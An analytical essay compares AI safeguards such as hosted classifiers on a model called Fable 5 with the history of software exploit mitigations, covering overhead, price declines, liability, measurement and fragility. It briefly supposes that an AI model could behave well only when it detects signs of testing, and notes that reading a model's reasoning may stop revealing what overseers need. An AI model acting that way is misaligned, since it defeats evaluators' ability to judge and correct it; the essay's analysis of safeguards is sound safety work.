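Fable 5's customers cannot switch off its classifiers the way the owner of a Linux machine can switch off processor protections. The history of people switching protections off therefore applies mainly to safeguards that users control, such as Claude Code's permission prompts. A customer who dislikes a hosted safeguard can complain, apply for special access or leave. All three affect the provider, so it has a reason to make the safeguard more precise.

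Users can switch from hosted models to open ones without falling far behind in ability. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the most advanced models by a year or less. If that gap persists, anyone willing to wait about a year, including a criminal, can run a similarly capable model at home without a hosted classifier. Hosted safeguards would then mostly delay misuse rather than permanently prevent it, though a year may be long enough to prepare other defences.

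Few companies train the most advanced models, so each default they choose reaches many people. But in *Securing AI*, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) expected responsibility to shift from vendors to users, because fixes for AI systems were expensive and incomplete. In one competition to make image classifiers harder to fool, the winning entry's accuracy fell from 79 to 62 percent, and attacks still succeeded more than half the time. After finding a bug, OpenAI decided against spending an estimated $4.6 million to retrain GPT-3.

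Their forecast was about half right, since providers left many content filters to deployers but kept control of the protections against the worst misuse. Control is similarly concentrated in the security record, where Microsoft and Apple choose defaults for most of their users. A developer such as Anthropic therefore resembles Apple more than the 38 suppliers of router firmware. Concentration speeds up adoption, but it also spreads mistakes. Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5 reached all its users at once, much as Linux's STIBP default did.

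### Measuring the benefit

AI providers can measure some things better than security engineers. Anthropic knows how often its classifiers block a request, but nobody seems to know how many Linux users have turned their protections off. Providers can also test a safeguard on thousands of attempted jailbreaks.

It is much harder to know how much harm a safeguard prevents. Suppose a disaster has a 1 percent chance each year, and a safeguard halves that chance. The chance of ten years without a disaster is then about 95 percent with the safeguard and 90 percent without it, so ten years without a disaster would be almost no evidence of whether the safeguard worked.

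Laboratory tests can overstate or understate the danger of an AI system. Lohn and Hoffman wrote in 2022 that demonstrated attacks on AI systems were often too unreliable to be useful to a real attacker. Williams-King and colleagues worry more about false reassurance. Some malicious software behaves harmlessly when it detects an analyst's virtual machine, and an AI model could also behave well only when it detects signs of testing. A stack cookie can't change its behavior in this way, so testers can trust what they observe.

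This uncertainty favours whichever side can produce numbers, as it did in the dispute over STIBP. A developer can count each day how many customers it refused, but may never learn whether any of them was planning an attack.

### Losses no company could pay

Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm to others only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose an AI company is worth $100 billion, and each year there is a 0.1 percent chance that its model helps cause $1 trillion of damage. A safeguard that halves this risk costs $200 million a year and prevents $500 million of expected harm, so it is worthwhile for society. But the company can lose at most $100 billion, which makes the safeguard worth only $50 million a year to its owners. The company would therefore have no financial reason to buy it, even if the law made it liable for all the damage.

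Most breaches are small enough for the company responsible to survive, as TJX did. The practitioner is pessimistic about making software companies liable, and even more pessimistic about extending liability to research on very powerful AI.

Organisations pay a great deal for safety when the loss would be their own. Williams-King and colleagues cite NASA, which spent about $30 million a year on a 400,000-line program to reach 0.01 bugs per thousand lines. That is four bugs in the whole program, compared with 6,000 to 20,000 at the usual professional rate. NASA would have lost the spacecraft if the software had failed, and it had no competitor selling cheaper flights.

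### How quickly falling prices offset a safeguard

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach set scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, a score of 75 percent on a PhD-level science exam cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

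If prices fall by a factor of *F* each year, they offset a safeguard's computing overhead *h* in 12 × ln(1 + *h*) / ln(*F*) months. At the rate above, ln(*F*) is 2.565, so falling prices would offset the 23.7 percent overhead of Anthropic's 2025 classifiers in 12 × 0.213 / 2.565 months, or almost exactly one month. Offsetting a safeguard that doubled the cost would take a little over three months.

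The result depends on which price estimate is used. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given ability falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) adjusted posted prices for quality and found that they fell by only about half in a year.

| Estimate | Yearly fall | Time to offset 23.7% | Time to offset a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13-fold | 1 month | 3.2 months |
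| Roodman and Bye, newly reached ability | 75-fold | 18 days | 1.9 months |
| Roodman and Bye, two years later | 4.7-fold | 1.6 months | 5.4 months |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | 2.1-fold | 3.5 months | 11 months |
| Zhu, per completed task | None | Never | Never |

The last row most weakens the case that falling prices will pay for safety. Zhu found that reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell, so buyers no longer paid less for a finished task. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed Zhu's quality-adjusted estimate by about two thirds. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other studies in which the yearly price fall ranges from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold. One month is therefore a reasonable figure for a fixed level of ability, but not for everything a customer buys.

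Competitors' prices fall too. Suppose a task costs $1 on an unprotected model and $1.24 on an equally able model with the classifiers. A year later, at Epoch AI's rate, the prices are 7.7 and 9.5 cents. The protected model still costs 23.7 percent more, and its developer remains a month behind on price for as long as it keeps the classifiers. That lag matters when the leading developers are only a few months apart.

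The security record supports this reply. Roodman and Bye's comparison implies that computing power got cheaper at about a sixth of AI's pace, fast enough to offset a 10 percent slowdown in under three months. Even so, software makers seldom adopted protections that slowed programs by more than 10 percent. They compared protected and unprotected programs on the same computer, and cheaper computers helped both.

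Falling prices matter more to a buyer with a fixed amount of work. Suppose a hospital spends $100,000 a year on a model, and safeguards would add $23,700 but prevent only $10,000 of expected harm, so it should decline them. A year later, the same work might cost $7,700 and the safeguards $1,800, so the hospital should accept them. This reasoning fails if the hospital spends its savings on a better model. It also covers only the cost of computation, and cheaper tokens do not help a virologist whose questions Fable 5 will not answer.

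### What the adoption record leaves out

The four security cases are a small sample, and they are not independent. Microsoft, Google, Apple, Intel and the Linux developers appear in several of them, and most of the protections target the same kind of bug in the same two programming languages. If one company copied another's default, the second decision adds little evidence.

The rough 10 percent limit on overhead may also be partly self-fulfilling. Engineers knew that companies wanted low overhead, and a team that expects companies to reject anything above the limit will keep optimising until it meets the limit, or give up. Nearly every protection that companies adopt will then have low overhead, even if companies would have accepted 12 percent overhead for one that stopped most attacks.

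Many protections that companies rejected probably left no record. Suppose companies considered 40 protections and adopted 8, and engineers published accounts of all 8 but only 4 of the 32 rejected ones. A historian relying on those accounts would put the adoption rate at 67 percent (8 of 12), when it was actually 20 percent. Academic prototypes are easier to trace, because researchers publish them whether or not anyone uses them.

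The AI cases have the opposite gap. They are recent, and companies that sell the models produced many of the figures. We know about Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5 because the company mentioned them in a safety document. If a developer quietly dropped a safeguard before launch, outsiders could not count it. In both fields, the order of events within a single case is better evidence than the share of protections that succeeded.

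### When a protection stops working

Adoption is also a poor measure of safety if the protection later fails. Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert (2026), in *On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations*, call a defence fragile if it is likely to fail once an assumption about its setting, its attackers or the other defences around it no longer holds. They mapped the steps in a memory attack, marked which steps each of 40 defences blocks, and used a program to search for routes that remained open.

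Some of those routes had gone unnoticed for years. Researchers took over a decade to show that randomising code could not stop attackers from reusing it. A version of SoftBound that skips checks on memory reads to reduce overhead let attackers misuse the values that the program read. Several researchers had assumed that checking writes was enough. Any attempt to lower overhead by checking less could leave a similar gap, including attempts to reduce the compute that AI classifiers use.

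Improving one part of a program can undo the protection of another. If a program combines Rust with C code protected by control-flow integrity, an attacker can use a bug in the C code to change an address that the Rust code later calls without a check. Jacobs and colleagues found 55 minimal combinations of defences that blocked every attack in their model when the program contained only C and C++, but only four of these still did when it also contained Rust. Control-flow integrity also loses its guarantee on graphics processors, where many AI models run, because these chips lack the non-executable memory and read-only code it relies on.

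A company can keep paying for a safeguard after it stops working. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million to build and $1 million a year to run, and prevents $3 million of expected harm a year. It pays for itself after two and a half years. If attackers find a way around it after 18 months, the company has lost $2 million by then, and loses another $1 million a year until someone notices. The wasted spending is more likely to continue when the safeguard is a default, because nobody has to decide each year whether to keep it.

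AI safeguards may need replacing sooner than exploit mitigations did. Compilers still use a version of the stack cookie that Cowan proposed in 1998, but a probe that reads a model's activations has to be retrained for each new model. But hosted safeguards are also easier to replace. Anthropic gave every Fable 5 user a new cybersecurity classifier in less than three weeks, while many routers still run firmware built with years-old tools.

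A safeguard can be replaced quickly only if a better one exists. Nothing can yet fully replace reading a model's written reasoning, so a company could accept a slower model to keep its reasoning readable and find, a generation later, that the reasoning no longer shows what the company needs to know.
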